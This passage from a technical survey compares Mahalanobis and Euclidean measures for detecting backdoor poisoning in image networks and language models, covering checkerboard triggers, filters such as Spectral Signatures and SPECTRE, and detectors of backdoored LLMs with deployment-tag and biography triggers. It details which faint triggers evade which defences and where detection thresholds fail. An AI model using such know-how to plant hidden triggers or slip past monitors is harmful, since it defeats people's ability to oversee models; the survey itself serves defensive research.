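The two remaining patterns were based on the covariance of the CIFAR-10 training images instead of a model. Each came from a search for the largest m within the same l_inf limit. One search varied the three colour values of each pixel independently, and its pattern succeeded 10 percent of the time. The other changed the three values together, which alters brightness but not colour balance, and its pattern succeeded 93 percent of the time.

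The free search included every pattern available to the restricted one, so its best Mahalanobis size must be at least as large. This doesn't prove that the less effective trigger had the larger m, because neither search was certain to find the best pattern and the study doesn't report the sizes they reached. Errors in the covariance probably don't explain the gap, because both searches used the same matrix and 50,000 images are enough to keep such errors fairly small.

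The penalised linear model described earlier would not predict this gap either, because at equal l_2 length it should respond to a colour pattern of very low variance at least as strongly as to a brightness pattern of somewhat higher variance. Some property of the network must therefore matter as well. Yang and colleagues suggest that unusual colour combinations may not give image networks a stable spatial cue.

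Regularity may also help. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so a repeating pattern produces the same response all over the image. Torralba and Weiss analyse a simple network of this kind, which measures the power at each frequency by applying wave-shaped filters, squaring the outputs and averaging them over all positions. A checkerboard has all its power at one frequency, where clean images have little, while salt-and-pepper noise spreads the same total over about a thousand frequencies. Such a network would respond much more to the checkerboard even if the two triggers had the same m. This explanation fits most of the results in the table, but it doesn't account for the difference between the stripes, and the checkerboard study didn't test it.

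The response also varies between models trained on the same poisoned data. The 10/255 checkerboard succeeded between 89 and 99 percent of the time in four convolutional networks, but only 50 and 36 percent in two transformers. The transformers were also less accurate on clean images, and Yang and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 is too small to train them well. Models trained without poisoning assigned at most 5.2 percent of checkerboard images to the attacker's class, so a large m doesn't make a clean model respond to a trigger. This agrees with Ramesh and colleagues, who found that networks trained on ordinary images rely mostly on the high-variance directions, even though the low-variance ones also contain useful information.

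Comparisons with earlier attacks again show that the l_inf norm is a poor predictor of attack success. With the same limit of 10/255 and 20 poisoned images, seven other attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded between 0.4 and 10 percent of the time. These attacks differ from the checkerboard in more than direction, and most were designed for a larger share of poisoned images. With 500 poisoned images and their published settings, they succeeded between 23 and 93 percent of the time.

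On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the checkerboard succeeded every time. Yang and colleagues suggest that it stands out more against smooth faces and backgrounds. This fits the Mahalanobis measure, since smoother images vary less along fine patterns, which would give the same checkerboard a larger Mahalanobis size. But the datasets also differ in resolution, number of classes and number of images, and they don't estimate the covariance of CelebA.

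### Detecting the checkerboard

Yang and colleagues tested the poisoned models and data against 19 published defences. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for five defences that classify individual samples as poisoned or clean.

| Detector | What it examines | True positives (%) | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | The model's response to changes in an image's frequencies | 49.1 | 13.9 |
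| ASSET | Loss after a training procedure that separates clean from poisoned data | 25.0 | 38.5 |
| PoisonSpot | Each sample's influence on the model during training | 5.0 | 73.8 |
| IBD-PSC | The model's confidence as its layers are rescaled | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Confusion training | Loss after training with deliberately wrong labels | 0.0 | 1.6 |

FREAK was the only one of the five to perform clearly better than chance. If its scores were Gaussian, its two error rates would match those of an informed test against a trigger with m of about 1.1. The true positive rates of ASSET, PoisonSpot and confusion training are imprecise because each run contained only 20 poisoned images, so each image changes the rate by 5 percentage points. Detectors that use hidden layers also failed. For example, Spectral Signatures flagged 15 percent of the clean images and none of the poisoned ones.

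None of the 19 defences tests the pixel values. Even FREAK, which alters the frequencies of an image, uses the model's output to assess the image. These results therefore show that the trigger is hard to detect through the model, but they don't test the link between Mahalanobis size and detectability in pixel space.

A rough calculation suggests that a pixel test could do much better. Grey images of 32 by 32 pixels, with a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel and power inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, have a standard deviation of about 0.078 along the checkerboard direction. A checkerboard of strength 10/255 has a length of 1.25, and dividing this by 0.078 gives m ≈ 16. In the Gaussian theory, a defender who knows the pattern can detect it at a much smaller m. A defender who uses only D² has even odds of detecting it at m = 8.6, just over half this value. Using colour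 images cannot lower m, because the defender can always ignore the colour.

Real images vary in how much fine detail they contain, so the false alarm rate could be higher than the Gaussian theory predicts. But Torralba and Weiss found that most of the frequency coefficients they examined in CIFAR-10 were close to Gaussian, so the test is worth trying. Each image would need its own test, because the 20 poisoned images are only 0.4 percent of the 5,000 in their class and barely change the class average. They add about 20 to Hotelling's T², far less than the 131 needed for even odds of detection with 3,072 features.

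Yang and colleagues calculate a score suitable for detecting the checkerboard, the projection of each image onto it, but they use the score to subtract the pattern instead. The attack still succeeded 50 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 after the subtraction, which is surprisingly high. Subtracting the whole projection from both a triggered image and its clean original should produce the same picture, except where pixels had reached black or white. Yang and colleagues don't examine whether those pixels account for the remaining success.

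### What people can see

A trigger that a statistical test detects easily may be hard for a person to see, and vice versa. Yang and colleagues describe their poisoned images as visually consistent with clean ones and print a few examples, but they did not ask people to tell the two apart. Their measurements therefore show how models and detectors respond to the trigger, but give little evidence of whether a person would notice it.

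According to *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020), adversarial noise should sit mainly in low-variance components, because people would notice noise in the high-variance ones. This is an intuition rather than an experimental result, and it doesn't hold in general. Adding 10/255 to every pixel brightens a photograph by about 4 percent of the full range, which few people would notice without the original beside it. This change lies close to the direction of greatest variance and, before clipping, has the same l_p norms as the checkerboard.

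People and networks can use different information in an image. Ramesh and colleagues filtered ImageNet photographs so that only a band of high frequencies remained. People could not recognise the example in the paper, but a network trained on such images classified about 65 percent of test images correctly. Whitening can make this kind of information visible by amplifying the low-variance directions. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial and clean images that looked alike before whitening often looked different afterwards.

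Image compression offers indirect evidence of the same difference. JPEG saves space largely by discarding fine detail that people are unlikely to miss. When Yang and colleagues compressed test images at a quality setting of 85 out of 100, the checkerboard trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 96 to 0.6 percent, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.6 to 92.4 percent. The poisoned model had been responding to detail that JPEG discards. Compression isn't a general defence against triggers, because it acts mainly on fine detail.

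Visibility also depends on viewing conditions. On a screen with pixels 0.25 mm wide, seen from 60 cm, a checkerboard repeats about 21 times per degree of the visual field along each row. People are most sensitive to patterns that repeat only a few times per degree, so they may miss a faint checkerboard. If they enlarge the image tenfold, the pattern repeats about twice per degree and becomes much easier to see. The checkerboard's l_p norms and Mahalanobis size stay the same, because both are computed from the image data, which haven't changed.

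Perceptual measures are designed to predict human judgements more directly. The structural similarity index compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, so its score can depend on whether a change falls on a smooth or a textured background. LPIPS compares the features that an image network extracts from two pictures, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Both measures need the original image as well as the altered one, and an inspector of a poisoned training set usually doesn't have the original. The inspector has to decide whether a single picture looks wrong. Testing how well people can do this would require showing them clean and triggered images separately, at a stated size and viewing distance.

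## Experiments with filters that clean poisoned training sets

A defender who suspects poisoning can try to remove the poisoned samples before training the final model. The defender first trains a network on the whole dataset and computes each sample's features, the outputs of one of the network's hidden layers. The defender then looks for outliers within each class, deletes them and trains a new network on the rest. Two such filters, Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE, differ mainly in whether they whiten the features first, so their results are the closest thing to a direct comparison of Euclidean and Mahalanobis scoring.

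For these filters, the relevant perturbation is the shift Δ between the average features of poisoned samples and clean samples with the same label. In this section, m is the Mahalanobis size of Δ, computed with the covariance of the clean features. This size can differ greatly from the trigger's size in pixels, because a network that has learned a trigger may magnify it.

### Spectral Signatures

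Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed this procedure:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each class, collect the features of its samples and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction v in which the centred features vary most, which is the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix.
4. Score each sample by the square of its component along v.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples expected.
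6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The filter relies on the variance that the poison adds. If a share e of the class is poisoned, the class covariance gains the term e(1 − e)ΔΔᵀ, the same term that causes masking. If Δ is large enough, its direction becomes the direction of greatest variance. In one attack that added pictures of cars labelled as cats, the published singular values imply that the poison raised the largest variance from about 207 to 645.

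Tran and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Suppose neither the clean nor the poisoned features have a variance above σ² in any direction. A cut-off on the score then separates the two groups, with error rates below e, if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/e.

At 5 percent poison, the guarantee requires Δ to be at least 11 times as long as σ, the largest standard deviation in any direction. This condition is Euclidean because it compares the length of Δ with σ even if clean features hardly vary along Δ. It is also stricter than necessary. In the attack with cars, Δ was about 5.6σ long, less than the 8.1σ required at that attack's share of poison, yet the filter missed at most 7 of 500 poisoned images in any of the main tests.

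Those tests covered 18 attacks on CIFAR-10, with a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. With 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 clean ones, the filter missed none or one of the poisoned images in 13 of the attacks, and 57 in the worst case. After retraining, the attack success rate was always within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a network trained on clean data. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a more varied class called "pets", the filter removed every poisoned image with that label.

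Simpler scores were worse at separating poisoned examples from clean ones. The l_2 norms of the clean and poisoned features overlapped substantially, and the same filter found no poisoned examples when applied to the pixels instead of the features.

### Why whitening helps

Spectral Signatures can miss a shift along a low-variance direction. Suppose 5 percent of a class is poisoned, and Δ has length 3 along a direction in which the clean features have variance 0.1. The poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 9 = 0.43 to this variance, for a total of 0.53. If the clean features have variance 10 in another direction, that direction still has the highest variance, and the poisoned samples look average along it. Δ would have to be 14.4 long for its own direction to have the highest variance.

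Whitening with the clean covariance turns Δ into a vector of length m. If the poisoned features vary in the same way as the clean ones, the largest eigenvalue of the whole class becomes

1 + e(1 − e)m².

In the example, m² = 9/0.1 = 90, so this eigenvalue is 5.3 while all the others are 1. Whitening has therefore exposed a direction that was previously invisible.

With a limited number of samples, the other eigenvalues scatter around 1 and can hide a small excess. Random matrix theory gives a sharp threshold for this, known as the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. With d features and n samples, the top eigenvector is informative about the direction of Δ only if

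e(1 − e)m² > √(d/n).

For 5,000 samples, 512 features and 5 percent poison, m must exceed a threshold of about 2.6. Just above the threshold, the eigenvector is nearly orthogonal to Δ. The squared cosine of the angle between them is 0.36 at m = 3, 0.85 at m = 5 and 0.97 at m = 9.5, the value in the example. A defender who knew the direction of Δ could remove about 71 percent of the poison at m = 2.6 by deleting 7.5 percent of the class, so the main difficulty near the threshold is finding that direction.

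The threshold rises quickly as the poison becomes rarer. It is 5.7 when 1 percent of the class is poisoned, and about 9 for 20 images in a class of 5,000, as in the checkerboard experiments. This may help explain why Spectral Signatures, which doesn't even whiten the features, found none of those 20 images.

### SPECTRE

The derivation assumes that the defender knows the clean covariance. SPECTRE, a filter from 2021, estimates it from the poisoned data with a robust estimator. For each class, it works as follows:

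1. Project the features onto the k directions in which they vary most.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean samples robustly.
3. Whiten all the samples with these estimates.
4. Compute an outlier score for each sample.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, again 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned samples, and retrain.

If h is a sample's whitened feature vector, its score is

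hᵀQh / tr(Q), with Q = exp(a(S − I)/(‖S‖ − 1)),

where S is the covariance of the whitened samples, ‖S‖ is its largest eigenvalue and tr is the trace. The constant a determines how strongly the score favours directions with excess variance. At a = 0 every direction counts equally, and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance D² divided by k. When a is very large, only the top direction counts, as in Spectral Signatures. The developers chose a = 4, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with variance 1.

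They chose a value between the extremes because each extreme failed in some of their tests. With 62 poisoned images and a three-pixel trigger, only one direction was useful, and its contribution to D² was lost among those of the other directions. With 500 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, the poisoned features varied in many directions. The top eigenvector was 36 degrees from Δ and didn't separate the groups, but D² worked well.

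The projection in the first step is needed because the features had 4,096 dimensions and each class had only about 5,000 samples. No fixed k worked in every case. With k = 100, SPECTRE removed 87 percent of the poison on average but only 4 percent in the worst case. An automatic rule that picks the k with the highest average score after whitening raised these figures to 98 and 87 percent.

Like any truncation of the principal components, the projection can also discard a shift along a very low-variance direction before whitening can reveal it.

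### Removal rates on the same attacks

SPECTRE's developers ran both filters on CIFAR-10 and gave each the true number of poisoned images. They also ran two reduced versions of SPECTRE, one without whitening and one that whitened with the ordinary covariance of the poisoned data. The table shows how many poisoned images each filter removed. The periodic trigger is a faint wave pattern. One of the two clean-label attacks alters images with an l_2-limited perturbation, and the other uses a generative network.

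| Attack | Poisoned images | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE without whitening | SPECTRE, ordinary covariance | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Periodic | 500 | 19 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Periodic | 250 | 2 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Periodic | 125 | 0 | 0 | 67 | 124 |
| Clean-label, l_2 | 125 | 1 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
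| Clean-label, generative | 250 | 47 | 246 | 239 | 250 |
| Clean-label, generative | 125 | 28 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

The three versions of SPECTRE differ only in how they handle whitening, so they provide the best evidence about its effect. Over the 18 attacks on which the developers compared them, the version without whitening removed 54 percent of all poisoned images, the version that whitens with the ordinary covariance removed 78 percent, and the full method, which estimates the covariance robustly, removed 99 percent. Whitening therefore helped even with a contaminated covariance, and robust estimation removed most of the remaining poisoned images.

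Spectral Signatures sometimes did worse than chance. Deleting the same number of images at random would have removed about 18 of the 250 periodic images, but the filter removed only 2. The poisoned images must have been closer to the class average along the top direction than most clean ones. With 125 one-pixel images, the filter deleted only clean images, and the attack success rate after retraining was 83 percent, versus 63 percent without the filter. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of this increase may be chance. After filtering with SPECTRE, the success rate was at most 0.4 percent in all 15 main pixel and periodic attacks.

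These results come from SPECTRE's developers. Spectral Signatures, the other filter, did much better in its original tests, where it usually missed at most one of 250 poisoned images. Here it missed 147 with a one-pixel trigger. SPECTRE's developers report reproducing the original set-up, and neither set of results explains the gap. The comparison between versions of SPECTRE doesn't depend on how Spectral Signatures performed.

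SPECTRE also failed in some cases. On nine other pairs of classes, it removed at least 118 of 125 images with a one-pixel trigger, but with a three-pixel trigger it removed at most one of 125 for three of the pairs. For dogs and cats, the attack still succeeded 67 percent of the time after retraining. The developers suspect that the network had already merged the features of clean and poisoned images before the layer they examined. Whitening can magnify a small difference between the groups only if that difference is still present in the layer's features.

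### What theory can prove about whitening

In a 2022 paper on federated learning, Wang and colleagues explain when SPECTRE's filter should work. Two of them also developed SPECTRE. In federated learning, a server trains a model from updates that many clients send, without seeing their data. The filter therefore examines each client's average features and removes suspicious clients instead of suspicious samples.

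The theorem assumes that the clean and poisoned features are both Gaussian, and that the poisoned features vary less than the clean ones in every direction after whitening. Let ξ < 1 be an upper bound on their whitened variance. If

m ≥ C√(ln(1/e) + ξ)

for a large enough constant C, the filter reduces the poisoned share from e to at most a constant times e³, or any other chosen power of e. The condition depends on Δ only through m, so its l_2 length doesn't matter. The proof requires a number of clients that grows like d²/e³, apart from logarithmic factors. For 32 features and a poisoned share of 15 percent, d²/e³ is about 300,000, while the experiments used 50 clients per round. The theorem therefore supports the choice of measure but doesn't guarantee the experimental results.

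Wang and colleagues then construct an example in which the filter fails without robust whitening. The clean features have a large variance in every direction except that of Δ, and all the poison sits at a single point along Δ. Without whitening, the top direction is almost perpendicular to Δ, so the poisoned clients lie near the centre and the filter removes only clean ones, which raises the poisoned share. Whitening with the ordinary covariance gives every direction variance 1, including Δ's, so the top direction is arbitrary and, with many features, probably still almost perpendicular to Δ.

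The example covers a score that uses only the top direction, but with many features, a score based on D² under the ordinary covariance would also fail because of masking. The construction proves that robust whitening is sometimes necessary, but Spectral Signatures works without it when Δ is long enough.

Even SPECTRE failed to stop the attack when training continued for a long time. With 15 percent of clients malicious, Wang and colleagues found attack success rates of 99 percent on handwritten characters and 76 percent on CIFAR-10 after filtering in every round. The seven other defences they tested left rates of 88 to 94 percent on CIFAR-10. A few malicious updates pass the filter in each round, and over many rounds the model learns the trigger from them. Wang and colleagues also used SPECTRE's filter to train a second model, stopped its training early and used it only to check predictions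 of the attacker's class. This reduced the attack success rates to 0.7 and 1.4 percent.

### The effect of the altered sample

When the attacker changes labels, Δ includes more than the effect of the trigger. A picture of a car labelled as a cat differs from the cats because it carries a trigger, but also because it shows a car. He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, analyse a simple case in which each class fills a disc of radius r in a two-dimensional feature space. The attacker adds a trigger a to one sample x from the first class and labels the result as the second class, which is centred at zero. As the number of clean samples grows, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the poisoned sample from its new class tends to

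4‖x + a‖²/r².

The factor of 4 appears because a uniform disc has variance r²/4 in every direction.

The distance therefore depends on the altered sample as well as the trigger. Suppose r = 1, the first class is centred at (−3, 0) and the trigger is (0, 1), which has a Mahalanobis size of 2. Adding the trigger to a sample at (−2, 0) produces a point 4.5 from the second class, while adding it to a sample at (−4, 0) produces a point 8.2 away. The trigger's size is the same in both cases under either measure, so it can't account for the difference.

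The result is not evidence that Mahalanobis distance works better than Euclidean distance. The classes are round, so the two distances differ only by a factor of 2/r and rank all samples in the same order. The analysis by He and colleagues also involves a single poisoned sample among many clean ones, so masking does not occur.

### A distance between whole distributions

Another approach compares the whole tasks that a clean model and a backdoored model are meant to perform. In *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe each task as a joint distribution of inputs and labels. Their "backdoor distance" is the largest difference between a function's average under one distribution and its average under the other, over all functions with values from 0 to 1. It is 0 for identical tasks and 1 for tasks whose distributions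 don't overlap.

For two Gaussians that differ only by a shift, a distance of this kind equals 2Φ(m/2) − 1, so it ranks shifts exactly as m does. This need not hold when the distance includes labels. Suppose every input has one correct label, and the backdoored task assigns all triggered inputs to the attacker's class, which is wrong for them. The two tasks then never give a triggered input the same label. By a formula that Tang and colleagues prove, the distance equals the share of triggered inputs in the backdoored task, provided that they are at least as common there as in the clean task. A faint trigger and a bright one with the same share therefore have the same backdoor distance.

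Tang and colleagues report that backdoor distance correlated positively with detectability in experiments with six detection methods on four datasets. They also argue that a trigger with a small l_p norm may be hard for one detector to find but not for others. The correlation suggests that comparing distributions can predict detection. It is weak evidence that Mahalanobis size can, because backdoor distance can stay the same while m changes.

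### Later tests of the filters

Later work has mostly re-examined Spectral Signatures. *GradSentry*, a 2026 paper on filtering data for language models, argues that such filters need plenty of data and struggle when poisoned samples are greatly outnumbered, which fits the threshold above. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tested the filter on models of computer code and found that its usual settings were suboptimal in more than two thirds of the attack scenarios. Using more than 10 eigenvectors worked best when the poisoning rate was low, while using three or fewer worked best when it was high.

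The variance that poison adds can explain this pattern. In the earlier example, a shift of length 14.4 adds about 10 to the variance at 5 percent poison, enough to make the shift's direction the one with the most variance. At 1 percent, the shift adds only 2.1, so every direction with a variance above 2.2 ranks ahead of the shift's direction. A filter that checks more eigenvectors has a better chance of including the one that reveals the poison.

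Removing most of the poison may not stop an attack. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026), Spectral Signatures removed 70 percent of the poisoned recordings but also 43 percent of the clean ones. The ratio of poisoned to clean recordings only halved, and the attack still succeeded 99.5 percent of the time. Neither this study nor the one on code compared Spectral Signatures with SPECTRE, so they don't test the benefit of whitening.

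The filter can also fail when the poisoned fraction is large. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.545 for Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-10 at 10 percent poisoning, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing, but doesn't explain the result. This may be because the 10 percent refers to the whole training set. If the attacker gave all 5,000 poisoned images the same label, they would make up about half of that class. Along Δ, the clean samples lie on average e‖Δ‖ from the class mean and the poisoned ones (1 − e)‖Δ‖. These distances are equal at e = 1/2, so the score can't separate the groups even if the top eigenvector points exactly along Δ.

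## Experiments with detectors that read a network's hidden layers

A defender may have a trained model and a set of clean data, and need to decide whether each new input is normal. A common approach is to estimate the mean and covariance of a hidden layer's features on the clean data, then flag a new input if its features have a large Mahalanobis distance D from the mean. Masking doesn't arise, as it can with a filter that cleans a poisoned training set, because the covariance is estimated from clean data. But the detector has to judge each input separately, and the defender doesn't know what kind of change to look for.

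### The original detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the detector on which most later versions build:

1. Run the training images through the network and average the features of each class.
2. Subtract each class's average from its images' features, and compute one covariance matrix from all the classes together.
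3. For a new image, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class average and keep the smallest.
4. Do the same at several layers and add up the results, with weights fitted by logistic regression.

They also adjust each image slightly to reduce its distance before the final scoring, which they found separates normal from abnormal images better.

Their justification is that if every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form that a network's last layer computes. But features with other distributions can produce the same form, so the Gaussian assumption needs testing.

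One test used a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer gave an area under the curve of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the network's confidence and 0.967 for ODIN, an earlier method that adjusts this confidence. Combining layers and adjusting the images raised the Mahalanobis result to 0.991, a larger gain than that from replacing confidence with distance.

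Lee and colleagues compared Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance on the same features in two tasks. Mahalanobis distance was better at separating CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones and at classifying images when the network had to add new classes without retraining. In the second task, the area under the curve of accuracy on old classes against accuracy on new ones was 40.0 percent for Mahalanobis distance and 32.9 percent for Euclidean distance. In a harder version, the areas were 22.1 and 17.1 percent.

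For adversarial examples, the main comparison was with local intrinsic dimensionality, a score computed from Euclidean distances to an input's nearest neighbours. The table gives the area under the curve for a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Local intrinsic dimensionality | Mahalanobis, fitted to the same attack | Mahalanobis, fitted to fast gradient sign only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
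| BIM | 0.963 | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.781 |
| C&W | 0.822 | 0.958 | 0.939 |

The two scores differ in more than their use of covariance, so comparing them gives only indirect evidence for Mahalanobis distance. The third column also overstates performance, because the defender fitted the layer weights to examples of the attack. Without those examples, the area for DeepFool fell to 0.781.

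### Correcting for feature length and background variation

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested the Gaussian assumption on networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. In many of these networks, the length of the feature vector varied far more, both between and within classes, than a Gaussian with a shared covariance allows. Inputs with short feature vectors had small Mahalanobis distances whether or not they were familiar. This extra variation can hide small shifts, as varying image contrast can.

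Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its l_2 length before estimating the means and covariance. They measured the share of unfamiliar images the detector missed when it wrongly flagged 5 percent of familiar ones. Averaged over 44 networks and five collections of unfamiliar images, normalization reduced this miss rate from 42.5 to 34.9 percent. It helped in 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions already had feature lengths close to what the Gaussian model predicts.

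A nearest-neighbour score on normalised features missed 48.9 percent on average and did worse than the corrected Mahalanobis score on every network. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so this baseline is equivalent to a cosine score. But it compares an input with individual training images, while the Mahalanobis score uses class averages, so covariance may not explain the whole difference between their results.

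Relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for background variation. It is the squared distance to the nearest class average minus the squared distance to the overall average, where the second distance uses the covariance of the pooled data. This correction lowered the average miss rate only to 41.8 percent, or 38.9 percent with normalised features.

The subtraction could also hide a trigger. After whitening with the within-class covariance, any direction in which the class averages don't differ contributes equally to both distances, so it cancels out of the relative distance. Ten class averages differ in at most nine directions, so in a ten-class network all the other directions cancel. In an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes and about as many features, few directions cancel completely.

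### Three measures on the same features

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison on language models in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They grouped safe examples into clusters and scored each new input by its distance from the nearest cluster's average. The anomalies were harmful requests, hateful text and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. The table gives the area under the curve for each measure at its best settings, averaged over these three categories.

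| Model | l_1 | l_2 | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.745 | 0.749 | 0.743 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.902 | 0.885 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.931 | 0.848 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.770 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.851 | 0.883 | 0.860 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.762 | 0.727 | 0.785 |

Mahalanobis distance came last on four models and first on one. Chen and colleagues suspect that the covariance estimates were unstable, but each cluster had at least ten samples per feature, which would give moderate errors for Gaussian data. The distribution of the features may matter more. On Llama 3, about 330 of the 400 features were inactive on most inputs. A feature that is nearly always zero has a tiny variance, so a single harmless activation can produce a very large Mahalanobis distance.

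Chen and colleagues also regularised the Mahalanobis scores with a constant c. On five of the six models, the best c was 0.1, the largest they tried. As c grows, the ranking approaches that of l_2, so a wider search should have brought Mahalanobis distance at least close to l_2 on every model. The results show that giving full weight to low-variance directions can do harm when features are sparse, but not that covariance is useless in general. On the models' ordinary activations, a Mahalanobis distance with one mean and one covariance averaged 0.893 on the five larger models, close to the 0.909 of the best method in the study.

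Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, found that Mahalanobis distance did much better than Euclidean distance on text embeddings, the vectors a language model produces to represent whole texts. In separating 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones, Mahalanobis distance had an area under the ROC curve of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for Euclidean distance. This comparison is fair only if the safe texts used for scoring were not also used to estimate the covariance. With 1,024 Gaussian features and 10,000 samples, Mahalanobis distance would separate new safe texts from those used in the estimate with an area of about 0.96, even though both sets are equally safe.

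Cosine distance can also do better than l_2. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, using 518 groups of ten prompts. The cosine score generally separated trigger-related prompts from the rest more sharply than l_2 did. This fits the results of Müller and Hein, since cosine distance ignores vector length.

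All these scores measure how unfamiliar a text is, and harmless text can also be unfamiliar. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the reference data, the area under the curve for their l_1 score fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. Adjusting the scores for each cluster, using labels for 1 percent of the harmful and unfamiliar harmless texts, raised the area to at least 0.96.

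### Triggers and unusual reasoning in language models

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested Mahalanobis detectors on backdoored language models. One trigger was a short deployment tag in the prompt. The other was a contextual trigger, a biography in the prompt describing a software engineer, which made the model give a fixed hostile reply. The table gives the area under the curve, counting only inputs on which the model behaved as trained. The last column shows results for their own method, which tests whether small changes to the model's weights affect its loss on an input in the same way as its loss on trusted inputs.

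| Trigger and model | Training samples | Mahalanobis | With normalised features | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| Biography, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |

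Both distances detected the tag trigger well once the model had learned it thoroughly, but performed close to chance on the biography trigger. People's jobs also vary in ordinary biographies, so this trigger may move the features in a direction where clean data vary. Functional attribution detected both triggers, so the contextual backdoor did leave evidence in the model, though finding it takes much more computation.

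Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found similarly uneven results. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. The reference data contained only easy questions with names from the first set, while the test used harder questions and new names. Across all tasks, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. The local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours, averaged 0.846 and 0.762.

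Detection depended much more on the task than on the measure. On Llama, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.925 across layers for addition but 0.525 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which the model had barely learned the faulty rule. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97. Johnston and colleagues found that a Euclidean measure of the shift also predicted success fairly well. This measure was the squared l_2 distance between the average features of normal and faulty prompts, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

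Johnston and colleagues got better results by scoring many inputs together. They adapted SPECTRE's score, whitening the test data with the trusted covariance, and the average area rose to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama.

Detection rates measured on attacks that ignore the detector overstate its protection against attackers who take it into account.

### Size in the input and size in the features

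A small perturbation δ changes the features by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the input. The l_2 length of this change can be much larger or smaller than that of δ, depending on how steeply the network responds. But if the features were a linear function of the input, their covariance would be JΣJᵀ, and the Mahalanobis size of the change could not exceed m, the Mahalanobis size of δ, because any weighted sum of the features would also be a weighted sum of the inputs.

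Nonlinear units remove this limit. Suppose training on poisoned data produces a unit that responds only when the input is more than four standard deviations from the mean in the trigger's direction. If the data are Gaussian, about one clean input in 32,000 activates the unit, so its output on clean data has a standard deviation of 0.0018. A trigger with m = 5 raises the average output to 1.08, about 600 times that standard deviation.

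The trigger activates this unit in 84 percent of triggered inputs, and a detector that measures D² in the features could flag nearly all of those. Measuring D² on the 3,072 pixels would catch only about 9 percent. A defender who knew the trigger could do better with the pixels, because the features contain no information that the pixels lack. The hidden layer helps a defender who doesn't know the trigger, because training has already found the right direction. In practice, a reference set of 10,000 inputs would probably contain none that activate the unit. The unit's estimated variance would then be zero, and the result would depend on how the defender regularises the covariance.

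In a real model, Mahalanobis distance detected the deployment tag better as training continued, even though the tag's size in the input stayed the same. *DUP* (2025) observes that triggers that are hard to notice in a text can cause clear anomalies in intermediate layers, and it combines Mahalanobis distances from several of these layers.

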